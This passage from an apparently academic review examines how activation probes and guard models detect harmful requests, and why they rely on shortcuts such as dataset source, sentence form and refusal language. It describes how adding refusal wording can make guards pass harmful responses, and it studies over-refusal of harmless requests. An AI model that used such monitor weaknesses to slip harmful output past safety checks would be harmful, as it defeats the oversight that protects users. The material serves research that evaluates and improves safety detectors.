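Fomin also tried to identify the shortcuts. The numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. He therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in this list is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. A linear classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight, or coefficient.

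If a feature signals malice in general, its coefficient should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. If the coefficient collapses when one dataset is missing, the feature owed its weight to that dataset. Fomin's measure, coefficient retention, is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient after training without dataset $i$. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence hurts the feature most.

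Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 after training on three datasets. The coefficient is 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.8 without the second, and 0.3 without the third. The ratios to the original coefficient are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. The feature looked like a strong sign of malice only because of the third dataset. A second feature that also starts at 2.0 but falls to 1.6 at its lowest has a retention of 0.8. A negative retention would mean that leaving out one of the datasets turned a sign of malice into a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

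Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

Some of the 14 shortcuts on Llama only identified a dataset and were about as common in malicious samples as in harmless ones. Six were harder to spot because they were much more common in malicious samples, so anyone who checked only how common they were would have taken them for sound evidence. One of these six kept just 3% of its coefficient when a single dataset was left out.

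A feature with low retention can still be relevant to harm. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts depended on the main password dataset, which supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password attacks. A feature that correctly represented "trying to extract a secret" would lose most of its weight without that dataset, and the formula would class it as a shortcut. Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one source, but somebody still has to inspect the feature to find out whether it relates to harm.

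Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that each sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. The samples therefore contain information about their source that a detector could exploit. This is unsurprising, since emails, trivia questions and password games differ in content as well as style.

### Remedies that failed

To remove information about a sample's source from the activations, Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some individual datasets changed much more, with one dataset of prompt injections gaining 21.4 points and another losing 34.4.

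He concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with the directions that identify an attack, so removing one kind of information damages the other. Some overlap is inevitable in a benchmark where most datasets have only one label, because a direction that identifies such a dataset also predicts its label. The result may therefore reflect this collection of datasets more than how language models represent harm.

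Six other remedies did little better. Adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second classifier can use it to tell the datasets apart, gained 0.4 points, but results for individual datasets varied widely between runs. Three schemes that gave datasets or attack types different weights in training lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points. Balancing malicious and harmless samples had practically no effect. Setting Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero gained the most, 0.7 points. Fomin didn't try every setting of these methods, but none came close to closing a gap of 8 points.

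Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features had even less effect, lowering the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

### From an available shortcut to one in use

An audit that counts phrases, full stops or labels can show that a shortcut is available to any detector trained on the data, but not that a particular detector uses it. To find that out, somebody has to change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the detector's verdict changes.

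Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) carried out both steps in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They studied guard models that judge an assistant's responses as well as users' requests, starting with two datasets that developers use to train such guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. The assistant refuses in 10,651 of them, and none of these refusals is labelled "harmful". In the other dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labelled "harmful".

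The pattern follows from how developers often build such data. They collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. The labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But a response can contain both refusal language and harmful material, and the training data include almost no examples of this. A guard can therefore learn that refusal language means a response is safe.

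In tests on nine guards, Feng and colleagues found that refusal language could lead a guard to pass a harmful response it would otherwise have caught. The three guards trained on the two audited datasets were the most affected overall. Unrelated sentences had much less effect on them, so the cause was not simply that the text had changed. Four guards whose developers have not published the make-up of their training data showed the same weakness to varying degrees.

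The other two guards were trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. These two guards were much less affected by refusal language, which misled them only slightly more often than unrelated sentences did. This suggests that the training data cause the weakness, but the guards also differ in other ways. Training the same guard on both kinds of data would be a cleaner test.

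Feng and colleagues also looked for the cause inside seven of the guards. They found a small set of internal components that contributed to the mistake and switched them off without retraining. On one of their main test sets, the average rate of these failures fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards' average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, barely changed on the unaltered responses, going from 75.3 to 75.0. The guards would therefore have scored about the same on a standard benchmark with the shortcut as with most of it removed.

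## Harmless requests that look harmful

Wang and colleagues found that probes with nearly perfect scores failed on requests from other sources. They then devised their edit test, which removes the harm from a request but keeps its form.

### Nearly perfect probes that fail elsewhere

Wang and colleagues trained each probe to separate one harmful collection from one harmless one, using the last-layer activation at the last position. They kept a fifth of the requests for testing. The harmful collections included AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones included Alpaca and Dolly, both sets of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was consistently above 98%.

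They then trained probes to separate Alpaca from another harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on collections that the probes had not been trained on. The table gives the range of results across seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Harmful training data | AdvBench detected | HarmBench detected | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
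| BeaverTailsEval | 12.1–43.4% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.4–15.2% | 0–7.5% | 4.8–11.0% |

Some of these probes did worse than flagging requests at random. When ForbiddenQuestions supplied the harmful training data, probes on six of the seven models flagged harmless Dolly instructions more often than harmful HarmBench requests. Even a probe that had learned only a weak signal of harm should have flagged the harmful requests more often.

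Sentence form could explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval consist of questions, while Alpaca is mostly commands, so a probe could separate the training data fairly well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss most of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are largely commands, and flag some of Dolly, which contains many questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though scoring Dolly's questions and commands separately would be a simple check. The explanation fits Llorente-Saguer's result that a direction fitted on AdvBench carried over well to HarmBench, since both are largely commands. Fomin's probe, which learned from a much wider mix of data, also detected most AdvBench requests without training on them. The collapse is real, but it is probably due in large part to the choice of training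 data.

The original tests were also very easy. Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes classifiers on the same datasets, using only how often words and short runs of words occur. Such a classifier estimates how much more common each word is in harmful requests than in harmless ones, then combines these ratios as if words occurred independently. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. In the three models for which Wang and colleagues compared layers, even probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words, reached 94% to 98%.

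They also compared three chat models with their versions from before instruction and safety training. Probes on both versions failed on AdvBench to about the same degree, so safety training neither caused the problem nor fixed it. In two of the three cases, probes on the earlier version did slightly better.

### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

For the edit test, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in each harmful request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They trained probes on three models, using four harmful collections, each paired separately with Alpaca and Dolly. Across these 24 combinations, the probes' accuracy was 98.6% to 100% on the original data and 8% to 37% on the edited requests.

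A question about bread is harmless, so the correct label is now "benign". An accuracy of 24% therefore means the probe wrongly flagged about 76% of the edited requests. Across all combinations, the false-alarm rate was between 63% and 92%.

The paper is inconsistent about which label is correct for the edited requests. Wang and colleagues write in the results caption that the probes keep "high accuracy" on these requests, although the figures beside it are low. They also predict that a detector that understood harm would do much worse on the edited requests than on the originals. Both statements make sense only if the correct label is still "malicious". In that case, an accuracy of 24% would be a good result, because the probe would have stopped flagging three quarters of the requests that had become harmless. But in their next experiment they treat high accuracy as correctly recognising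 harmless content, which settles that the correct label is "harmless".

In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the edited requests to keep their harmless meaning but remove their original sentence pattern. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The table shows the same results as false-alarm rates.

| Model | Source of the requests | Edited | Edited and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
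| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The requests were harmless both before and after the paraphrase, so their form must have caused most of the false alarms. But the original form may not be the only thing that mattered, because a language model wrote the Alpaca instructions, and GPT-4o's paraphrase may have moved the requests towards their style as well as away from AdvBench's.

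Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the original harmful requests in the same way. Doing so would have shown whether the probes detect almost only sentence form or also something closer to harm, because they would keep flagging the paraphrased requests only in the second case.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the requests' alarming vocabulary. Most XSTest requests are questions, so sentence form could have contributed here too if the harmful training data were questions. Probes trained on other data, including Schwarz's, have given conflicting results on XSTest.

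### What the edit test proves

The probes' training data contained no harmless requests in the form of an AdvBench request. In that data, form and actual harm both predicted the label, so training did not favor harm over form. The mean-difference direction in the invented three-component example failed for the same reason. The edit test therefore shows that probes trained this way rely heavily on form, but not that the activations lack information about harm.

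Wang and colleagues also blame the probes rather than the underlying models. When they asked three of the models directly whether a request was malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. But this test used the original AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly requests, and a word count does nearly as well on collections like these. Asking the models about the edited requests would have been more informative.

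*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) gives some further evidence that asking helps. Adding a classification instruction after the request, before reading the activations, improved detection on benchmarks that the probe had not seen in training. Even an instruction with no meaningful criterion improved the ranking of requests, while naming the real criterion helped mainly at low false-alarm rates. The information a probe can find at the end of a request apparently depends partly on the task the model is preparing to do.

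A fairer test of the activations is to put harmless lookalikes in the training data and see whether a probe can learn the difference. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* for instructions that attackers hide in the material an AI agent reads. On six open models, standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like attacks. Adding such texts to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16% in applications that were part of the training data. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, compared with 91% without the added data.

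The activations evidently held useful information that the standard probes had not used. Some of that information may be superficial, because the same training data also improved a text-only filter. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and with how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold. Google's developers take similar precautions with their own probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the data for detecting cyberattacks include legitimate security requests, such as questions about past breaches and requests to review code for vulnerabilities.

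XSTest allows a comparable test on ordinary requests, because alarming words appear in both its harmful and its harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for probes trained on XSTest, well above the 0.728 of the best classifier that used only text. The probes did worse on OR-Bench, scoring 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection of harmless requests that look harmful, with a set of harmful requests included.

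At their default threshold, these probes flagged at most 3% of Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench. So a probe can learn to discount the alarming words in one collection and still make many mistakes on lookalikes that other people produced in a different way.

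### Refusal triggers

Even without a separate detector, chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they mistake them for harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace it to how developers teach models to refuse. Developers typically fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, but most of those requests also contain harmless material. For example, if a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the words "create a video", the model may learn to refuse harmless requests with those words too. Xue and colleagues call this harmless material a refusal trigger.

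To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a version that kept those events but removed the harm. They accepted a version only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 kept every person, thing and action but used different words, level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number.

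Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a loss that balances refusing against answering:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term rewards refusing harmful requests, and the second rewards answering harmless ones. With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. One model trained this way refused at least 96% of the requests at every level, which shows little about what triggers refusals, so the results for α = 0.2 are more useful. The Llama 3 model in the table is a version altered to refuse very little.

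| Harmless test requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Xue and colleagues found that refusal fell as the requests became less like the training data. Rewording the requests without changing their content made almost no difference, and the rate dropped substantially only when the rewriting removed people, things or actions. Since their triggers keep the setting and most of the events of the harmful request, this suggests that refusal depended more on subject matter than on exact wording, though both are part of what a request looks like rather than the harm itself. Paraphrasing had a much larger effect on Wang and colleagues' probes, perhaps because their edit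 had already replaced the harmful subject and left mainly the sentence pattern.

The decline at level 3 overstates the effect of similarity, at least for Llama 2. Before any fine-tuning, that model refused 22.2% of the triggers but only 3.2% of the level 3 requests, because dropping details had made the requests less suspicious.

Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the activations of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on refusals. For each harmless request in Koala, a set of dialogue prompts, they measured the cosine similarity between its activations and those of every trigger at the last token position, averaged over the layers from the fifteenth onward. They then averaged the similarities for the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers. On average, the requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

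A difference in averages doesn't show how well closeness would predict the refusal of a single request. The direction of causation is also unclear, because by the later layers the activation at the last position may already reflect the coming refusal. Two requests could then lie close together because the model is about to refuse both, even if they have little else in common.

Resemblance to harmful requests can't explain all of the over-refusal that Xue and colleagues produced. After ordinary fine-tuning with Alpaca as the harmless data, the altered Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of the school math problems in GSM8K, up from none, and a Qwen model refused 30.4%. These problems hardly resemble requests for criminal help, so the models may have learned to answer whatever looked like Alpaca and refuse much of the rest. The training method also matters, since reinforcement learning with the same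 harmless data produced no refusals on GSM8K. Using the triggers themselves as harmless examples reduced the Llama 3 model's refusal rate from 95.75% to about 1%.

### Do over-refused requests look harmful inside the model?

If models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, the activations for both should be similar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this on three chat models in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025). They trained probes at every layer on 100 harmful requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then applied them to 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The probes separated the harmful requests from the Alpaca instructions with high accuracy, but classified the OR-Bench requests as harmful.

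They conclude that the models distinguish poorly between over-refused requests and malicious ones, but their probes have the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' because the training data contained no harmless requests that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues had even removed any Alpaca instructions that a model might refuse, which excluded the harmless examples closest to harmful ones.

Their other results also point to a difference between harmful requests and lookalikes. They translated the activations at each layer of the Llama model into the words the model would most likely produce. Harmful requests gave words such as "sorry" and harmless ones gave words such as "sure", while lookalikes gave a mixture. The models also often answer lookalikes. On OR-Bench's hard set, the unmodified Llama model refused 65% of requests, but the Mistral and Qwen models refused only 15% and 19%. A probe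 can evidently classify a lookalike as harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, asked whether the two kinds of refusal use the same direction in activation space. They studied a somewhat different kind of over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless task because the text it has to work on is alarming. Someone may, for example, want to translate a question about a dangerous chemical. Their main experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B five tasks and produced 48 over-refusals, all of them in translation or sentiment analysis, along with 75 refusals of harmful requests and 157 answers to harmless ones. From the average activations in these groups they computed two directions:

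$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}},\qquad v=\mu_{\text{harmless, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

Maskey and colleagues compared two directions at layer 17, one from the average of the answered requests to the average of the harmful ones, and one from the same starting point to the average of the over-refused ones. The cosine between the directions was 0.41, which the researchers describe as partial overlap. Some of this overlap arises because both directions start from the same average. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5, even though the two refused groups would be no closer to each other than to the answered group. A cosine of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that over-refused requests resemble harmful ones.

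Maskey and colleagues then removed the harmful-refusal direction from the model's activations by subtracting each vector's component along it. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 55% to 25%. The direction thus plays a large part in both, but a somewhat larger part in the correct refusals, which fell by about 69%, than in the mistaken ones, which fell by about 55%. Adjusting the activations separately for each task worked better, because it eliminated the mistaken refusals and the model still refused 30% of the harmful requests.

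Maskey and colleagues found that activations clustered mainly by task, and that over-refused requests lay inside the cluster for their task, near requests the model had answered. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding, but every translation request in the Maskey study opens with much the same instruction, so shared wording would bring these requests together. The lookalikes in OR-Bench have no such common opening. Maskey and colleagues' probe also separated over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but they warn that the two groups came from different datasets and the probe may have separated them by dataset.

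A replication with twelve tasks and two more models weakened the claim of separate directions. Maskey and colleagues calculated how well the best single direction could capture each set of task-specific directions. On Llama it captured 79.7% for harmful refusals but only 46.9% for over-refusals, a gap of 32.8 points. The gap was 4.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.2 on Gemma-3-4B. The cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.67 on Llama this time, and 0.90 on Gemma. So far, any clear difference between the two kinds of refusal has appeared only in Llama.

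Across the twelve tasks, Llama's reaction to alarming text also depended heavily on what the user wanted done with it. The model refused 36.7% of harmless translation requests and 24.0% of requests to pick out keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech and 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words. The number of requests per task varied widely, with 49 for translation and 645 for keywords, but the differences in refusal rates are too large for that to explain.

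### Alarming words against harmful content

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that models react mainly to vocabulary. Kwon separated harm from alarming words by sorting existing requests into four groups of 120, then recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused them. He fixed his labels and list of alarming words before looking at any results.

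| Requests | Source | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | AdvBench | 100% |
| Harmful, without them | AdvBench | 100% |
| Harmless, with alarming words | XSTest | 59% |
| Harmless, without them | Alpaca | 8% |

A logistic regression gave harm a coefficient of 5.12 and alarming words one of 2.20, and Kwon concludes that refusal depends primarily on harm. The 5.12 is hard to interpret because it must depend on a penalty or stopping rule in the fitting procedure. The model refused every harmful request, so a higher coefficient for harm would always fit the data slightly better, and an ordinary regression would have no finite best value. As Kwon points out, the coefficient for alarming words mixes their effect with every other difference between XSTest and Alpaca, so the gap between 59% and 8% is an upper limit on what the words contribute.

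He repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of the harmful requests without them, and 12% of the harmless requests with them. Harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 (coefficient 2.83), and alarming words multiplied them by about 1.7 (coefficient 0.55). These figures are more trustworthy than the earlier ones because SmolLM2 did not refuse every request in either harmful group.

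The comparison within AdvBench is good evidence that these two small models don't need the listed words to refuse, but weaker evidence that they respond to harm, because every harmful request came from AdvBench and every harmless one from somewhere else. A model that had learned to refuse requests in AdvBench's style would produce much the same results. Ruling that out would require a fifth group, made up of harmless requests in AdvBench's sentence form, like the edited ones that Wang and colleagues' probes often flagged.

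## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

In Kwon's experiment, a request's source predicted its label. Matched pairs avoid this weakness because each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request from the same source. The two requests also share a topic and have a similar form, but they are for different actions. For example, one might be for help analysing a malicious program after an attack on a company, and the other for help adapting the program for release. Schwarz used such pairs to test probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. His study is the most direct test of whether a probe trained on the usual data can tell a harmful action from legitimate work on the same subject.

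### How Schwarz built the pairs

Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz read and labelled every draft. The 450 pairs he accepted form four sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The set of 70 is the main test because he generated it separately and first reviewed it without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful, or how any probe had scored it. It has seven pairs in each of ten request categories. Qwen 2.5 32B drafted two candidate pairs for each of the 70 places, with 20 to 38 words per request. Schwarz accepted 132 of the 140 candidates and kept one for each place.

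His labelling rule depends on the action requested. A request is harmful if fulfilling it would do harm or materially help somebody do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone does not make a request harmful, and a request to translate, moderate or defensively inspect harmful text counts as legitimate. Authorisation matters only if the text mentions it. He was to mark a request as uncertain when he could not determine the action, the target or the likely effect.

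Schwarz then adapted a method from Llorente-Saguer to fit a mean-difference direction on each of five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 32B. He used versions of the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model that other developers had altered to remove refusals. For each component of the activation, the probe used the largest value at any position in the request. He used a second batch of AdvBench and Alpaca requests to choose the layer and the threshold, which he set to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests, and he changed nothing after that.

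### Good rankings and bad decisions

As a broad test, Schwarz had the probes separate 320 unseen AdvBench requests from the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. He then applied them to the 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful request ranked higher | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 pairs | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
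| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The Llama probe flagged every harmful request and all but one of the legitimate ones. A rule that blocked everything would have made only one more mistake. Yet at the same threshold, the probe flagged none of the harmless requests in XSTest, so an operator who had tested it only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

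The other three sets of pairs gave similar results. Across the five models, the probes detected 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and flagged 47% to 100% of the legitimate ones.

The legitimate requests in the pairs scored much higher than those in XSTest. In all five models, the middle 80% of their scores lay entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores. Their subject matter is an obvious explanation, but length may also contribute. XSTest requests are typically shorter, and a probe that keeps the largest value of each component gives a long request more chances to reach a high value. Comparing legitimate requests of different lengths on the same topics would show how much length matters.

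### Correct order without a usable threshold

The probes ranked the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so their scores do carry information about the action or something that goes with it. As in the earlier example with two pairs, such scores may still leave no usable threshold. Three invented pairs show how large the resulting error can be:

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
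|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10 | 8 |
| Fraud | 7 | 5 |
| Stalking | 4 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one in every pair, but every threshold misclassifies at least two of the six requests. A threshold of 6, for example, misses one harmful request and flags one legitimate one. The AUROC reflects this problem because it also compares requests across topics. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67.

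Schwarz measures the problem with balanced threshold error, which averages the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate requests flagged:

$$\text{balanced threshold error}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{harmful requests missed}}{\text{all harmful requests}}+\frac{\text{legitimate requests flagged}}{\text{all legitimate requests}}\right)$$

In the invented example, the lowest possible value is one third. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, has an error of 0.5.

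For the real pairs, he left the probe unchanged but used the pairs to choose the threshold. He split them into five groups, keeping both requests in a pair in the same group. He found the best threshold on four groups, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. The error rate was between 0.229 and 0.329, or 32 to 46 mistakes in 140 requests.

With the original thresholds, the same probes made 52 to 70 mistakes. Choosing a better threshold removed between a third and a half of each probe's mistakes. The rest remained because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. An operator would need to collect some matched pairs before choosing a better threshold.

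Schwarz also tested whether the exact pairing mattered by randomly reassigning the legitimate requests within each category. On Llama, the harmful request then ranked higher in about 71% of pairs, compared with 83% of the true pairs. That 71% is hardly better than the model's AUROC of 0.701, which ignores categories. Broad categories such as "fraud" therefore explain little of the overlap on Llama. A pair's narrower subject or shared phrasing seems to shift both requests' scores together. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the drop was smaller, from 93% to 88%, and could be due to chance.

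He calls this pattern an "entanglement wall" and set criteria for it before running the evaluation. To show the pattern, a probe had to do very well on the broad test, lose more than 0.10 of its AUROC on the pairs, still rank pairs better than chance, and have a balanced threshold error above 0.20, all with statistical confidence. It also had to miss too many harmful requests or flag too many harmless ones. The probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The results for the two Qwen models were mixed, mainly because their balanced threshold error could plausibly be as low as 0.171, which is below the 0.20 cutoff.

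### Other probes trained on the same data

The mean-difference direction is a very simple probe, so Schwarz also trained a logistic regression, an SVM with a curved decision boundary, and a small neural network on the same activations. He again set each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests.

These probes made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. Across the 15 combinations of model and classifier, they detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs and flagged at most 21% of the legitimate ones. The most sensitive probe, logistic regression on Mistral Small, detected 47 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 5 legitimate ones. Each of the 15 probes still detected at least 92% of unseen AdvBench requests.

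Both kinds of failure could have the same cause. AdvBench and Alpaca are so different that many boundaries separate them almost perfectly, and training on them gives little basis for choosing among those boundaries. But the boundaries can give different results for requests that resemble neither dataset. The mean-difference method classified nearly all of the matched requests as harmful, while the other methods classified most of them as harmless.

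Logistic regression ranked the matched requests better than the mean-difference probe, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. With the threshold set on these pairs, its balanced error was 0.164 to 0.300, lower than the mean-difference probe's on every model. Some of the overlap between harmful and legitimate requests therefore comes from the mean-difference probe's simple fitting method rather than from the activations.

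Schwarz ran the same test on two TF-IDF classifiers, one based on words and one on characters. They separated AdvBench from XSTest with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, so the broad test is easy even without any representation of meaning. On the 70 pairs, their AUROCs fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance. The activation probes' scores fell much less, so the probes had learned useful information beyond word frequencies, though not enough to make good decisions.

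Qwen 2.5 32B could also distinguish the requests when asked directly. Schwarz gave it 151 pairs from two of the other sets, in both orders, and asked which request would do more harm if fulfilled. It answered correctly in both orders for 144 pairs, while the probe on the same model ranked 132 correctly. The model's task was easier in one respect, because it received both requests at once and didn't need a threshold. Still, it could evidently use distinctions that the probe's score did not fully reflect.

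### Training on matched pairs

Training on matched pairs should help if training on AdvBench and Alpaca leaves the boundary undefined. Schwarz tried this on Llama, Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model, using the activation at the last position of the user's message. He trained each classifier on about 56 pairs and tested it on the other 14 or so. AUROC rose to 0.980 to 0.995, and balanced threshold error fell to 0.036 to 0.114, or 5 to 16 mistakes in 140 requests. Without retraining, these classifiers still had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs.

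The activations therefore contain enough information to separate most of these pairs. But this doesn't prove that they represent purpose, because classifiers that only count words or characters also reached an AUROC of about 0.95 when Schwarz trained them on the pairs. Word counts can separate unseen pairs only if some words are consistently more common in one type of request. For example, the legitimate requests might often contain "review" or "prevent", because those words describe the kinds of work that qualify as legitimate under his rule.

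Verbs such as "analyse" are relevant because they often name the requested action. But a classifier that treats "analyse" as a sign of legitimacy would also pass a request to analyse when a house is empty so that someone can burgle it. To recognise that request as harmful, the classifier would have to combine the verb with the rest of the sentence. If the verb alone is enough to label most of the pairs correctly, the pairs rarely test this ability.

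Schwarz also tested whether the activations added anything to a text-only classifier. On the set of 70, adding the activation classifiers' predictions lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.005, which is indistinguishable from no change. This is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison, where the activation classifiers scored a few points higher than the word counts, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

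The classifiers also succeeded on the other two sets, so it is less likely that they had learned only quirks of the first 70 pairs. But language models drafted all the sets to similar criteria, and the same person reviewed them, so the sets may share some verbal habits. Training a classifier on word counts alone from the 70 pairs and testing it on the other sets would show how much of the transfer those habits explain.

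Even if a classifier trained on the labels could recover them perfectly from the activations, the model might not use this information to decide how to respond. The classifier might also be detecting some difference between the two halves of the pairs other than purpose.

Another of Schwarz's experiments avoids training on the pairs. He assembled 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, labelled them himself, and checked that none had the same text as a request in the pairs. He fitted several probes on this collection. The best used a whitened mean difference, which gives less weight to features that vary widely among requests with the same label:

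$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the components vary, separately and together, within each class. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 1 on both a topic component and an action component. The ordinary mean-difference direction gives the two components equal weight. Suppose also that they vary independently within each class, with a variance of 4 for the topic component and 0.25 for the action component. Whitening then gives the topic component a weight of 0.25 and the action component a weight of 4, which is sixteen times as large.

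On the 70 pairs, this probe ranked the harmful request higher in every pair on all three models, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold from the new collection, it detected 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, it detected 81% to 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of the legitimate ones. The probe performed far better than the original probes without training on matched pairs.

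These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. He also changed the training data, the message format and the way of combining positions at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to whitening alone. The threshold had flagged only 1 of the 479 harmless requests he used to check it. It flagged a much higher share of the harmless requests in the pairs, which shows that even this more varied collection of 479 contained few requests as difficult as those.

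### Why the XSTest figures differ

Schwarz's mean-difference probes flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. The two studies used different training data, thresholds and activations, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

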